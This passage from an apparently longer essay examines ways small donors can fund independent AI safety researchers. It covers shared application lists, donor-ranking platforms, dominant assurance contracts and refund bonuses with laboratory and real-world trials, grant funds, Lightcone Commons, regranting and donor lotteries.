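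In 2023 Nonlinear tried to make the arrangement permanent. Through the Nonlinear Network, an applicant could submit one form, or paste in an old application, and reach about fifty funders. Each funder saw a list suited to their interests and could contact applicants directly. In a talk at the Foresight Institute, *Nonlinear Network Information Session*, Woods reported that the first round had gone well and described plans for later ones. Some would use matching, or quadratic funding, which gives larger matches to projects with many supporters. The $500,000 came from the earlier emergency fund, so it doesn't measure what the Network achieved. It is unclear whether the Network still operates. Lightcone Commons and grantmaking.ai now do some of the same work.

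A shared list also doesn't stop people from waiting. One commenter worried that funders would see that fifty others had the same application and save their money for people who had applied only to them. Another asked who would stop a harmful project that a careful fund would have rejected. If fifty funders each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving such a project, the chance that at least one approves it is 92%. The risk is lower if all the funders are small, because several of them must make the same mistake before the project reaches its funding threshold.

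Donors must also trust whoever runs the list. A reader of Nonlinear's *Apply to >30 AI safety funders* liked the idea but did not trust Nonlinear to handle it, and later withdrew part of the criticism. Nonlinear replied that it made no funding decisions and only helped funders and applicants find each other.

### Ranking the donors

Drescher's next project, AI Safety Impact Markets, was meant to reduce duplicated checking by showing donors whose judgement to follow. It was based on the observation that some donors have a few hours a year for research, while others learn about promising projects every day at work or from the people they live with. The goal was to find the well-informed donors and let those with less time copy them.

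To do this, it first had evaluators score projects that had already produced something. Donors to those projects then earned points, with more for giving earlier, giving more, and choosing projects that scored well. Finally, the platform recommended new projects based on who had supported them, giving more weight to donors with more points. In one of its examples, the first donor to a successful project ranked second, just behind someone who gave later but gave more.

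Points for early gifts were a good way to discourage waiting, because a donor who held back would lose standing. But as with other rankings, if many donors follow the same few people, their gifts no longer provide independent evidence that a project is good.

By autumn 2023, 38 donors had registered interest, with combined giving budgets of $391,000 a year, or about $10,000 each. The platform changed its name to GiveWiki that October, and by November the total had reached $700,000. These figures are what the donors planned to give to all causes, not what they gave because of the platform. When the total was $614,000, GiveWiki told potential recommenders that they could probably influence less than 10% of it, or about $61,000 at most.

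Actual use may have been far lower. Drescher contacted more than 500 people over a year and got about fifty expressions of interest, the first ten or so from friends. Only five of the fifty answered a feedback survey, and none of those five had used the platform. Drescher's explanation was that there were too few AI safety donors, perhaps a hundred in all, and that they already knew of enough good projects to use up their budgets. That fits poorly with what donors told Nonlinear, but people who say they can't find projects may still not want to learn a new system.

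The ranking also depended on a lot of unpaid or lightly paid work. GiveWiki's *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023* (2023) reports that the platform recruited ten evaluators for its third round, but some turned out not to have time. There was so much to assess that only two pieces of work got more than two evaluations. The organisers dropped the scores for individual pieces of work and used the evaluators' overall ratings of each project instead.

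Missing data also affected the recommendations. A group that ran AI safety events came second in the evaluators' ratings but was not among the top recommendations because too few of its donors had registered their gifts. The top projects had support scores of 213 and 212, a difference that GiveWiki thought was probably meaningless.

Drescher announced in *GiveWiki and the Markets of Impact* that GiveWiki had reopened to all causes in April 2024, after less than a year of focusing on AI safety. The newsletter had published nothing further by July 2025.

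Drescher had hoped that people would one day be able to trade the points, so that investors could back projects early and sell their share of the credit if the work succeeded. Others also hoped for such "impact markets", and Manifund began as an attempt to build one. After its first round of speculative funding, Manifund had to wait six months for the projects to finish before anyone could judge them, and in the meantime it moved into regranting. In September 2026, it reported that nobody had signed up for a conference session it had proposed on the future of impact markets. Manifund still hopes to return to the idea, but in the short term it plans to support regrantors and expand its main platform.

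## Do conditional pledges solve the problem?

Each of the thirty donors may hold back for fear of giving $1,000 to a researcher who never raises the other $29,000. An assurance contract removes that fear. Donors pledge $1,000 each, and the organiser collects the money only if the pledges reach $30,000 by a set date. Otherwise, the donors can use their money elsewhere.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains the idea with a town that must build a six-foot dike before a flood. Some residents might stay at home in the hope that others will do the work. Even those willing to help might not come if they fear too few others will, because a half-built dike won't hold back the river. If the mayor promises to start only when enough workers turn up, nobody risks wasting their effort, but residents can still hope to leave the work to their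 neighbours.

### What a refund leaves unsolved

If there are exactly thirty possible donors and the other 29 have pledged, the last pledge means the $30,000 funds research worth 300,000 units of good. Without that pledge, the money would be refunded and do 240,000 units of good elsewhere, so the pledge adds 60,000 units. If fewer than 29 others pledge, the donor gets the $1,000 back and loses nothing.

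So the only harm a pledge can do here is the trouble of making it. The donor has to read the proposal, enter card details and leave the money tied up for some weeks. Donors who expect the campaign to fail have no reason to take that trouble, and if all thirty expect failure, the campaign raises nothing. Tabarrok notes that if agreeing takes even a little effort, such as walking to the town hall, the only stable outcomes are that everyone agrees or that nobody does.

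Refunds also don't help when possible donors have never heard of the researcher, or have heard but don't care. And if there are more than thirty possible donors, each can still wait for the others to pay.

### Paying donors when a campaign fails

Tabarrok's solution was the dominant assurance contract, which also pays pledgers a bonus if the campaign misses its minimum. Suppose the bonus is $50, which does 400 units of good if the donor gives it away. The table shows how much good a $1,000 pledge adds compared with not pledging.

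| Pledges from other donors | With a refund only | With a refund and a $50 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 28 or fewer | 0 | 400 |
| Exactly 29 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 30 or more | −8,000 | −8,000 |

If there are exactly thirty possible donors, each has only 29 others, so the bottom row can't occur. Pledging is then the best choice whatever the others do, which economists call a *dominant* strategy. A donor who expects the campaign to fail pledges to get the $50, and a donor who expects the other 29 to pledge also pledges, to make the research happen. The same reasoning applies to all thirty, so the campaign succeeds and the organiser never pays a bonus.

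Now suppose there are 40 possible donors and the minimum is still $30,000. The case in the bottom row can now occur, so pledging is no longer always best. If 35 people pledge, any one of them would do better to withdraw and give the $1,000 elsewhere. If 20 pledge, each of the other 20 would gain $50 by joining. The outcome is stable when exactly 30 people pledge, but the contract doesn't determine which 30.

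If the forty can't see each other's pledges and all reason the same way, each ends up pledging with a probability of about 80%, and the campaign succeeds about 84% of the time. That is a good result, but it depends on all of them knowing how many possible donors there are and agreeing on what the research is worth.

The contract works differently if the research is worth less than what the donors' money would do elsewhere, say 200,000 units compared with 240,000. Nobody then wants to be the thirtieth to pledge, but 29 people are happy to pledge and collect $50 each. The stable outcome is that the campaign falls exactly one pledge short and the organiser loses $1,450.

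Many of the objections to dominant assurance contracts concern the difference between these two cases. A reader of one proposal for using them pointed out that if a project needs everyone to contribute, free riding is already impossible and an ordinary refund is nearly enough. Otherwise, people can still free ride despite the bonus. The bonus does stop people from staying out because they expect everyone else to.

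### When the organiser doesn't know what donors would pay

A researcher rarely knows how much the work is worth to each possible donor. Tabarrok also analysed this case and concluded that, under certain assumptions, the organiser's profit grows in proportion to the number of people who might pledge. Taylor (2023), in *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, found an error in this conclusion. Under the same assumptions, the profit grows only with the square root of that number, so four times as many people only double the profit.

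Suppose each person would pay some amount between $0 and $2,000 to have the work done, with every amount equally likely, and only they know what it is. The organiser does best by requiring about half of them to pledge, and the campaign then succeeds about half the time. People in this model care only about their own benefit, so the main reason to pledge, apart from the bonus, is the chance that their pledge decides the outcome. That chance is about 8% with 100 people and 4% with 400. If *Z* is the most that anyone would pay and *N* is the number of people, then:

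average amount raised ≈ 0.2 × Z × √N

This average includes failed campaigns and is net of the bonuses the organiser pays.

| Possible donors | What the work is worth to all of them | Average amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,000 | $4,000 |
| 400 | $400,000 | $8,000 |
| 1,400 | $1.4 million | $15,000 |
| 10,000 | $10 million | $40,000 |

The campaign succeeds about half the time, and the researcher needs the $30,000 only if it does, so raising an average of about $15,000 is enough. That takes about 1,400 people, who together value the work at nearly fifty times its cost. The best contract in this model also requires a bonus about as large as the pledge, which few researchers could offer.

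The outlook is much better if the organiser can be sure of a minimum amount that every donor would pay. If thirty people would each certainly pay more than $1,000, the organiser can ask each of them for $1,000 and Tabarrok's simple argument applies. A researcher may therefore do better by approaching thirty people who clearly care about the work than by appealing to a large crowd. A commenter who had found the same square-root rule thought that larger campaigns would still need a benefactor.

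Taylor's model probably underestimates how willing charitable donors are to pledge, because they also care about how the research benefits other people. A 4% chance of producing 60,000 units of good is a stronger reason to pledge than a 4% chance of a private benefit worth $1,500.

### Why a bonus can make people wait

The economist Robertas Zubrickas proposed a different kind of bonus in 2014. The organiser sets aside a fixed sum and, if the campaign fails, divides it in proportion to what people pledged:

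donor's bonus = (donor's pledge ÷ total pledges) × bonus fund

With a bonus fund of $1,500, a donor who pledges $1,000 gets $75 if the pledges total $20,000, and about $52 if they total $29,000. A person who pledges alone gets the full $1,500, so a situation where nobody pledges can't be stable.

The formula ignores when people pledge. *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding* (Damle, Moti and colleagues, 2018) explains why this causes trouble on a website that shows the running total. A donor who pledges in the last hour gets the same bonus as one who pledged on the first day, and by waiting can see whether other people will pay for everything. If all the donors wait for this reason, the result is what the paper calls a race condition: they all try to pledge at the deadline, and the campaign may fail because they misjudge what the others will do.

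Their solution is to pay more to people who pledge early. In one version, the organiser credits early donors with more than they pledged, for example an extra $1,000 for the first donor, $500 for the second, $250 for the third, and so on. If twenty people pledge $1,000 each and the campaign fails, the first gets about $136 from the $1,500 fund, the second gets $102 and the last gets $68. Damle and colleagues show that in their model each donor then does best to pledge on arrival, and the campaign raises exactly its target, provided the project is worth more to the donors than it costs. They thought an earlier scheme, which rewarded early pledges through a prediction market, was too hard to explain to ordinary donors.

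### Testing bonuses in the laboratory

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) tested bonuses on students at Purdue University in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student privately learned how much they would receive if the project went ahead, a random amount between 20 and 100. They could pledge as often as they liked but couldn't withdraw a pledge, and everyone saw each pledge and the running total. Two projects with different bonus rules were open at the same time, and a group could fund both, one or neither.

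All failed campaigns gave refunds. Some also paid students a bonus of 20% of their pledges, and others paid this bonus only on pledges made in the first minute.

| Bonus | Campaigns that succeeded | Average shortfall when they failed | Average bonus cost per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86 | 0 |
| 20% at any time | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29 | 21 |
| 20% in the first minute only | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 50 | 13 |

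Both bonuses helped campaigns succeed. The difference in success between the two bonus designs could be due to chance, but the early bonus was clearly cheaper. It also led people to pledge earlier. By the halfway point, campaigns with the early bonus had raised 234 on average, compared with about 165 under either of the other rules. The any-time bonus brought most campaigns to the point where one person could profitably supply the rest, but the median campaign took 110 of the 120 seconds to get there. These campaigns were often decided in the last few seconds, as Damle and colleagues' argument would suggest.

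The size of the bonus mattered too. Campaigns with a 10% early bonus succeeded only 49% of the time, not much more often than those with none. Under all the main rules, campaigns also succeeded less often in later rounds, because students learned to wait for each other. Researchers who repeatedly appeal to the same group of donors might have the same problem.

Cason and Zubrickas also found in an earlier experiment, *Donation based crowdfunding with refund bonuses*, that bonuses substantially raised the success rate when people could choose between several projects. This is encouraging for donors choosing between several researchers.

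These experiments are good evidence that a bonus can help a group coordinate, but they leave out much of what makes research hard to fund. The students were earning money for themselves, and every project was worth more to the group than it cost. They didn't have to find projects or judge whether they were any good. Cason and colleagues suggest testing bonuses on a mixture of good and bad projects, and running field experiments.

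### A book review, some dinners and a website

People on the online forums where AI safety researchers and donors meet have tried these contracts. In January 2023, Panickssery, a writer, offered to review a book on writing style if at least ten people each sent $20. If fewer paid, each would get $25 back. Nine people paid, most of them after the economics blog Marginal Revolution mentioned the offer, so Panickssery lost $45.

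Panickssery thought this was close to success, since in theory exactly ten people should have paid. But in theory, nine people should also pay if a review isn't worth $20 to anyone. Panickssery suspected that many of the nine had joined for the novelty or because they expected the offer to fail. Since people couldn't see how many others had paid, the result may also have been chance.

That summer, Panickssery tried to raise at least $700 for seven weekly dinners in Berkeley, offering contributors a 25% bonus if the total fell short, which it did. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* (Mowzer, 2023) reports that the payment links were broken for the first few days. One of the top comments called the offer a scam, and another asked whether it was legal.

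Yaseen Mowzer, a programmer in South Africa, knew of two other trials. In one, the Center for Election Science raised $300 from 20 people, three of whom pledged in the last half hour. The other was an attempt to raise 2,500 units of play money for a dark colour scheme on the prediction site Manifold. It missed its target, but the developer added the scheme anyway, so people who had not pledged got it too.

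Mowzer then asked for $629 to spend a month building a website for such contracts. He had planned to ask for $829, but the chance of success at that amount was only about 30%, according to a prediction market. He tried to persuade readers that the project would fail without them. One reader replied that this was "egregiously wrong", since no single reader's pledge was essential, but pledged $50 anyway.

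The appeal raised $2,172.67 from 57 people, who gave between $5 and $100 each. It passed its target after Tabarrok wrote about it on Marginal Revolution, and people kept giving. Those later donors could no longer affect whether the campaign succeeded, and they had no chance of a bonus. They probably liked the idea or wanted Mowzer to have more time for it. The extra money let him work on the site for three months instead of one.

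The site, EnsureDone, opened in late November 2023 with three projects. Mowzer planned to spend the next few months looking for more projects, and said he was unlikely to post on the forum again. He has since posted there, but not about how the three projects did. The blogger Scott Alexander also funded a similar site, Spartacus.app, as a "backup" to EnsureDone, according to *spartacus app*.

Two of these five trials clearly succeeded, Mowzer's and the Center for Election Science's. None of the five tried to raise more than $700 in real money. Mowzer was also raising money from people who enjoy unusual economic ideas. A researcher who needs $30,000 can't assume donors will be as keen to take part in an experiment.

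### How Manifund's minimums work

Manifund uses ordinary assurance contracts, without a bonus. Applicants set a minimum, a deadline, and a larger funding goal. Donors get their money back if total offers fall short of the minimum or Manifund doesn't approve the project. After a project reaches its minimum, further gifts don't depend on what other people give.

AI Safety Camp, the part-time research programme that once accepted Richard Möhn, has used this system for three fundraisers. For the latest, Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* set a minimum of $20,000 and a goal of $90,000, with a deadline of 6 March 2026. With 41 days left, nobody had offered anything. The table, based on Ellen's Manifund account, shows what each fundraiser had received when the organisers first withdrew money from it.

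| Edition | Minimum | Largest gifts | All other gifts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | $28,000 | Two of $15,000 | 15 gifts, $18,257 | $48,257 |
| 11th | $15,000 | $20,000 and $12,020 | 17 gifts, $7,980 | $40,000 |
| 12th | $20,000 | $40,000 | 4 gifts, $290 | $40,290 |

All three reached their minimum, but none would have done so without the largest gifts. In the 12th edition, one donor gave twice the minimum, so the other four had no effect on whether the fundraiser succeeded. The 10th edition is closer to the case of thirty small donors. Its fifteen smaller gifts came to about two-thirds of the minimum, and either of the $15,000 gifts was enough to cover the rest. By the time of the first withdrawal, the fundraiser would still have reached its minimum if any one gift had been missing, but not if the two largest had both been missing.

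The refund rule did give the organisers an argument to use with donors. During the 10th edition's fundraiser, they warned that five people had offered $7,000 and would get it all back unless others offered another $21,000. Later donors could therefore see that their gifts might also release other people's money.

The camp is an established programme with many former participants, so it should find donors more easily than a newcomer would. There is less evidence about minimums for smaller projects. In 2024, Manifund ran an impact market, where people bought shares in projects' future funding or prizes. Manifund completed the purchases only if the offers covered a project's minimum costs. Twelve projects reached their minimums and raised about $50,000, an average of roughly $4,200 each. That would pay for a few weeks of work or some computing, but not six months' salary. These figures don't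 show how likely an individual researcher is to succeed, because they leave out projects that missed their minimums and because the buyers could also hope to make money.

### Who pays for the bonus?

A bonus would put someone's money at risk. In the laboratory, a failed campaign with the early bonus cost the organiser about 13% of the target. For a $30,000 campaign, that would be nearly $4,000, more than a month's living costs on the lean budget. Someone who needs a grant to leave a job would find it hard to take that risk.

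The organiser could raise the target to cover the bonus. Cason and colleagues calculated that if a project costs 273 and the organiser asks for 300, the early bonus roughly pays for itself, because more campaigns succeed. The organiser keeps an average of 16.4 per campaign with the early bonus, 15.4 with no bonus and 3.1 with the any-time bonus. But these are averages, and a researcher who runs only one campaign could still lose the full amount.

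A platform or a richer donor could take the risk instead. Suppose a sponsor covers the early bonus for a $30,000 campaign, and success rates match those in the laboratory. The sponsor pays about $1,280 on average, which would do about 10,200 units of good elsewhere. The bonus raises the chance of success by 23.5 percentage points, and each success does 60,000 units more good than refunding the donors, so the bonus adds about 14,100 units. That is somewhat more than the money would do elsewhere, even if the donors keep the bonus for themselves. The any-time bonus isn't worth paying for, because it adds only 10,200 units and the money would do about 17,100 elsewhere.

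The bonus may also fail to motivate charitable donors. If the sponsor would otherwise have given the $50 to a good project, a donor who passes it on to an equally good project does no extra good. A donor who sees this has no reason to want the bonus, so it works best on people who treat it as their own money.

A researcher's willingness to offer a bonus might also be a sign that the project is good. According to *Signaling Quality*, organisers of strong projects are more willing to offer a bonus because they are less likely to fail and have to pay it, and an experiment supported this. But a fundraiser's success depends on how popular the project is, which may have little to do with whether the research is good. A well-known researcher can therefore offer a bonus at little risk even with a weak plan, while an unknown researcher with a strong plan is more likely to have to pay.

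The law is another obstacle. Readers of Mowzer's proposal argued about whether US regulators would treat a pledge with a possible cash profit as an investment. One who had researched the question thought that refund bonuses were legal if organisers took certain steps, but that the legal work was the main reason no crowdfunding site offered them. Another reported that the payment company Stripe required written approval for any crowdfunding. A fiscal sponsor would have a further reason to hesitate, because it holds money for charitable purposes and the bonus would go to private individuals.

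### Is the stated minimum true?

An assurance contract protects donors only if the minimum is the amount the researcher needs. A researcher who sets it at $30,000 and attracts $24,000 gets nothing, so researchers may be tempted to set it at $5,000 and hope for more. Donors may then pay $8,000 to someone who still can't leave their job.

The camp's minimums were far below its full costs. The 10th edition had a minimum of $28,000 and cost $189,000. The organisers had said that the minimum might pay for only a reduced version, and they found much of the rest elsewhere. An independent researcher could likewise describe what would happen at the minimum and at the full goal. Donors may still overlook a realistic minimum if the goal is much larger. A commenter on the 11th edition's appeal thought that its $300,000 goal made people feel their gifts wouldn't matter, although the minimum was only $15,000.

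Researchers may instead be tempted to set the minimum too high. Someone who could start on $15,000 might ask for $30,000 so that every donor feels essential. If the pledges then stop at $24,000, the researcher will want to take the money anyway, and donors who expect this have less reason to pledge. The Manifold developer who added the dark scheme after missing the target helped users, but made any later threat of the same kind harder to believe. The organisers of AI Safety Camp had a similar problem. Another donor might reasonably have believed them when they said the 10th edition wouldn't happen without more money, but by the 11th a commenter warned that they could say "this may be the last AI Safety camp" only so many times.

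A bonus gives the researcher a reason to cheat in a different way. If 29 people have pledged $1,000 each, the researcher can pay each of them $50 and get nothing, or secretly pledge the last $1,000 and collect their $29,000. Donors might not mind if the research still happens, but the secret pledge means the true minimum was $29,000. A platform that offers bonuses would therefore need to check who is pledging. Panickssery could have secretly added a tenth $20 pledge, but paid the $45 instead.

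### Can the researcher wait for the deadline?

A long campaign gives more donors time to find the researcher, but the researcher can't spend the money until it succeeds. Waiting six weeks costs little for someone who is still earning a salary, but for someone between grants it costs $7,500 at $5,000 a month, a quarter of the whole sum. A researcher between grants may do better to accept $3,000 straight away, or to set a lower minimum that covers the first month or two.

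Deadlines also tend to move. Manifund extended one of AI Safety Camp's fundraising deadlines by two weeks, at the organisers' request, to keep the fundraiser from failing. This was probably the right decision, given how much the camp went on to raise. But if donors expect an extension, they have less reason to pledge before the original date, and their money stays tied up for longer. A researcher who has to answer an employer or sign a lease by a certain day has a more believable deadline, and should tell donors what it is.

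During the campaign, the researcher will usually apply to larger funds as well. If one of them offers the full $30,000 in the fourth week, the researcher should cancel the pledges so that donors can use their money elsewhere. If a fund instead sees $24,000 in pledges and adds the last $6,000, the research goes ahead, but the donors' $24,000 may only have replaced money the fund would otherwise have given.

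## Is it better to let someone else choose?

Even with conditional pledges, thirty donors have to find the same researcher and commit by the same date. They could instead pool their money and let one person or committee choose whom to fund. The table lists the main ways to do this as of December 2026, along with quadratic funding, in which a formula divides a sponsor's money.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What $1,000 buys | Open to a $1,000 donor? |
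|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Full-time staff | On average, a thirtieth of a $30,000 grant | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | Each funder, usually by following chosen evaluators | Nothing directly | No, it wants funders who may give $50,000 or more in a round |
| Manifund's regranting programme | Regrantors, each acting alone | $950 towards a regrantor's budget | Possibly, but Manifund recommends it for people giving $50,000 or more a year |
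| Donor lottery | One donor, at random | A 1 in 30 chance of directing $30,000 | Giving What We Can, the main organiser, has stopped |
| Quadratic funding | All the donors, through the formula | $1,000 for the researcher, plus a match | Only while a sponsor is running a round |

### What $1,000 does in a fund

A fund reaches the funding threshold by adding small gifts together before anyone chooses a researcher. Suppose a fund's managers rank applicants who each need $30,000 and pay them in order until the money runs out. With $1 million, they pay the first 33 and have $10,000 left. Another $1,000 would not fund anyone else that day. But if the fund had $1,019,000, the same gift would let it pay a 34th researcher.

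A donor can't predict the fund's total to within $30,000, so a $1,000 gift pays for a thirtieth of a $30,000 grant on average, as in Kagan's butcher example. If the managers carry leftover money into the next round, the gift also counts toward the next grant.

The extra grant goes to the best applicant the fund would otherwise have refused, who is probably less promising than its typical grantee. If that applicant's work is worth 8 units per dollar, giving the fund $1,000 is worth 8,000 units on average. Offering the $1,000 to a single researcher was worth 5,000 units when the other donors' total could be anything from $0 to $60,000, and 1,000 units when the outcome depended mostly on one large fund.

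This reasoning assumes that the fund spends what it receives, but that can change, as it did at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 327 grants worth $12.16 million over sixteen months, averaging about $37,000. The fund approved 37% of applications. In 2025 it gave only about $1.2 million, and when it closed in August 2026 it still had about $3.7 million. A gift made in its last year may have sat unspent for months.

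### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds. Many went to people working alone. LTFF's *May 2021* (2021) describes a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi for a year of independent alignment research while moving into the field from theoretical computer science.

The fund closed because its managers wanted to do other things. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons. Few funders supported AI safety when the fund began, but by 2026 several others were making many grants. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, admitted in the LTFF closing announcement that he had begun to limit the legally awkward grants he considered to those its parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, could handle.

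Parikh also doubted that full-time grantmaking suits people who want strong views of their own. Full-time grantmakers spend little time on technical work or building organisations, so they may struggle to spot good but unfashionable ideas. LTFF had relied mostly on people who did such work and made grants part-time.

The Transformative AI Fund, by contrast, has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. EA Funds is hiring a second grantmaker. It credits a similar move to full-time staff for the recent growth of its Animal Welfare Fund, and it hopes a full-time team will also answer applicants faster.

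Individuals can still apply, but they may no longer be the priority. EA Funds argues that the field already has many fellowships, courses and grants for developing people, and far fewer ways to start new organisations. A researcher with an unusual project fits the aim of starting new organisations better than someone who wants six months to retrain. Parikh, who advises the new fund, says the legally awkward grants are still within its scope and the charity is trying to make them easier. EA Funds expects few grants above $300,000.

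LTFF's managers kept control of three-quarters of the remaining balance and gave the rest to the new fund as starting money. They didn't pass on the name, because they thought LTFF's record reflected the judgement of particular people. A donor who trusted LTFF therefore has to assess the new team separately. EA Funds promised a first public report before the end of 2026 and asks donors to judge it by such reports.

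Giving What We Can, which evaluates funds on behalf of donors, doesn't yet recommend the new fund. It says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it approached eight possible evaluators in 2026 and that only one, a nuclear weapons policy fund, was ready for assessment. It plans to assess the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027. Its Risks and Resilience Fund takes small gifts now, but will hold much or all of the money it has received since October until those assessments are done. This delay is a drawback for a donor who wants to support AI safety soon.

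Small donors lost another option in 2026, when Longview Philanthropy closed its *Emerging Challenges Fund*. Since 2022, the fund had collected money from more than 2,000 donors and granted over $3.5 million, or about $1,750 per donor, to organisations rather than individuals. Longview decided that a public fund needed too much sustained attention and that its own strength was advising major donors.

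### How Lightcone Commons splits the bill

Lightcone Commons lets several large funders choose projects separately and share the cost of those they agree on. Evaluators rank applicants in the order they would fund them. Each funder then ranks the evaluators, the applicants, or a mixture of both. Software turns these rankings into grants using a method that Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund developed.

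When two funders want to support the same researcher, they pay in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one has $3 million, the other has $1 million, and both would pay the full $30,000. The first pays $22,500 and the second $7,500. If the smaller funder thinks only the first $20,000 is worth paying, it pays $5,000 and the larger one pays $25,000. Alice and Bob would gain much less by waiting for each other under this system. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger and one of the evaluators, accepts that funders could still game the system to some extent, but thinks others would notice.

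Funders pay 5% on top of each grant (2% to the evaluators and 3% to the platform), which comes to $1,500 on a $30,000 grant. The time required matters more to a small donor than the fee. Habryka suggests about ten hours for a funder who doesn't already trust any of the evaluators, and fifty for one who picks projects directly. At $60 an hour, ten hours are worth $600, which is reasonable for someone giving $50,000 but far too much for someone giving $1,000.

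Small donors can therefore take part only through a fund that joins in, as LTFF did with most of its final balance. Access is easier for researchers, who can apply as individuals with a short form. The platform offers them fiscal sponsorship if their work counts as charitable. The first round closed on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due two months later. Habryka planned a round every three months after that, with some direct grants in between.

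Evaluators can be overloaded too. Mowshowitz reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round had more than 200 applications left after an initial filter, and that each evaluator was supposed to spend 30 hours on them, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent longer and still felt short of time. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their field, so an unusual proposal has a good chance of funding only if somebody chooses to read it.

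### Regrantors

Manifund gives each of its regrantors a budget of $100,000 or more. No committee has to approve their grants, and Manifund says it can get money to a recipient in less than a week. A regrantor can also offer money to someone who has not applied.

The case for part-time grantmakers rests on diminishing returns. A part-time grantmaker who works in interpretability may know two or three excellent people who need $20,000. A full-time grantmaker with millions to spend will fund the people they rate most highly and then move on to weaker candidates. So the part-timer's first $100,000 may do more good than the full-timer's last $100,000, even if the full-timer is better at the job. For the same reason, the part-timer's advantage shrinks as their budget grows.

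Manifund looks for regrantors who judge projects well, have at least five hours a month to spare, and know parts of the field that other funders don't. It mostly avoids people who already have easy access to grant money. It tells regrantors to favour small, local grants that a larger funder hasn't seen, because its donors don't want to replace that funder's money.

In the 2025 programme, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund lists 146 grants for the programme, averaging about $13,700. More than half were below $10,000. Some grants clearly supported individuals, including $38,000 for general career support and about $21,000 from two regrantors for one person's experiments with language models.

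But much of the money went to organisations. Manifund reports that five regrantors gave $365,000 to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Ten of the 146 grants account for more than 40% of the total. A donor who wants to support independent researchers should therefore check what a regrantor has funded before adding to that regrantor's budget.

For 2026, Manifund wanted at least $2 million, enough to give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each. Its more ambitious plan would cost $5 million and give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. Donors can support the whole programme, choose a regrantor or nominate a new one. Manifund asks them to contribute 5% towards its running costs, so $950 of a $1,000 gift would reach a regrantor, about a fourteenth of an average grant.

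Manifund says the programme suits people who give at least $50,000 a year and don't know the field well. A smaller donor can get some of the benefit free, because regrantors publish their reasons for each grant. The donor can read those reasons and help fund the rest of a project that a regrantor has only partly paid for. Even if the project is already fully funded, the donor learns whose judgement to watch.

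Anyone with at least $50,000 to give can now fund their own regranting budget through Manifund, which handles the agreements and payments. Manifund tested the idea with Leo Gao, whose microgrants programme had made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical AI safety, by the time *Find funding fast* was published. Gao wanted ambitious ideas that "others might be hesitant to fund". Such programmes give researchers more places to apply, but they don't help small donors pool their money.

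### How a donor lottery works

In a donor lottery, thirty people each pay $1,000 into a pot, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where all $30,000 goes. Each has a 1 in 30 chance of directing $30,000, so on average each directs $1,000, the same as without the lottery.

| | Thirty separate gifts | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Money each donor directs on average | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Checking, at five hours per person who decides | 150 hours | 5 hours |
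| Largest grant one donor can make | $1,000 | $30,000 |
| Chance that a given donor directs any money | Certain | 1 in 30 |

The winner can justify more than five hours of checking, since even a 40-hour week averages only 80 minutes per donor. The winner can also fund the researcher's whole budget without waiting for anyone else. If nobody else would have funded the work, the pot produces 300,000 units, an average of 10,000 per donor.

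The donors don't have to agree on what to fund. If twelve prefer interpretability, ten policy and eight theory, as in the earlier example, an interpretability supporter wins 40% of the time, a policy supporter 33% and a theory supporter 27%. On average, each group directs as much money as it paid in, and the winner has enough to fund someone properly.

The lottery can run with fewer than thirty donors if someone guarantees the pot. Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* explains that a wealthy benefactor makes up any shortfall and receives the unsold tickets. If only twelve people enter a $30,000 lottery, the benefactor adds $18,000 and holds 18 of the 30 tickets, while each donor still has a 1 in 30 chance of winning. The benefactor has a 40% chance of losing control of the $18,000 and a 60% chance of gaining control of the donors' $12,000. The expected loss and gain are equal, so guaranteeing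 the pot costs the benefactor nothing on average.

Giving What We Can gave each entrant a range of numbers whose size was proportional to their gift. To prevent cheating, it set a time in advance and took the winning number from a US government agency's public source of random numbers at that time, so anyone could check the result.

A lottery helps only if giving *n* times as much would let a donor do more than *n* times as much good, as Carl Shulman explains in *Creating donor advised fund lottery* (2016). A researcher with a $30,000 threshold easily meets this condition, but one who can use any sum for computing may not, unless the saving in checking time makes up the difference. Shulman also considered ordinary gambling as a way to turn a small gift into a large one, but taxes and the gambling company's profits would take too much of the money.

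### From the first draw to the last

In *Donor lotteries*, Shulman (2016) introduced the idea to a wider audience with the example of Alice, who has $1,000 to donate and could easily spend more than that on checking charities. She gives the money to a larger donor's charitable account in return for a 1 in 100 chance to direct $100,000.

Paul Christiano, the researcher who later funded Richard Möhn, held the first draw in January 2017. He had planned to guarantee a pot of $100,000 for a 1% fee, but instead set the pot at $45,650, which removed his own risk, and dropped the fee (Christiano, 2017, *Donor lottery details*). Organising the draw took three or four hours. Nearly ten years later, Habryka listed the winner, Timothy Telleen-Lawton, among the funders for the first round of Lightcone Commons, with about $200,000.

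EA Funds ran later lotteries, and then Giving What We Can took over. The pots grew to as much as $2 million in January 2023. A year later the largest was $100,000, and Giving What We Can was looking for new benefactors to guarantee bigger pots.

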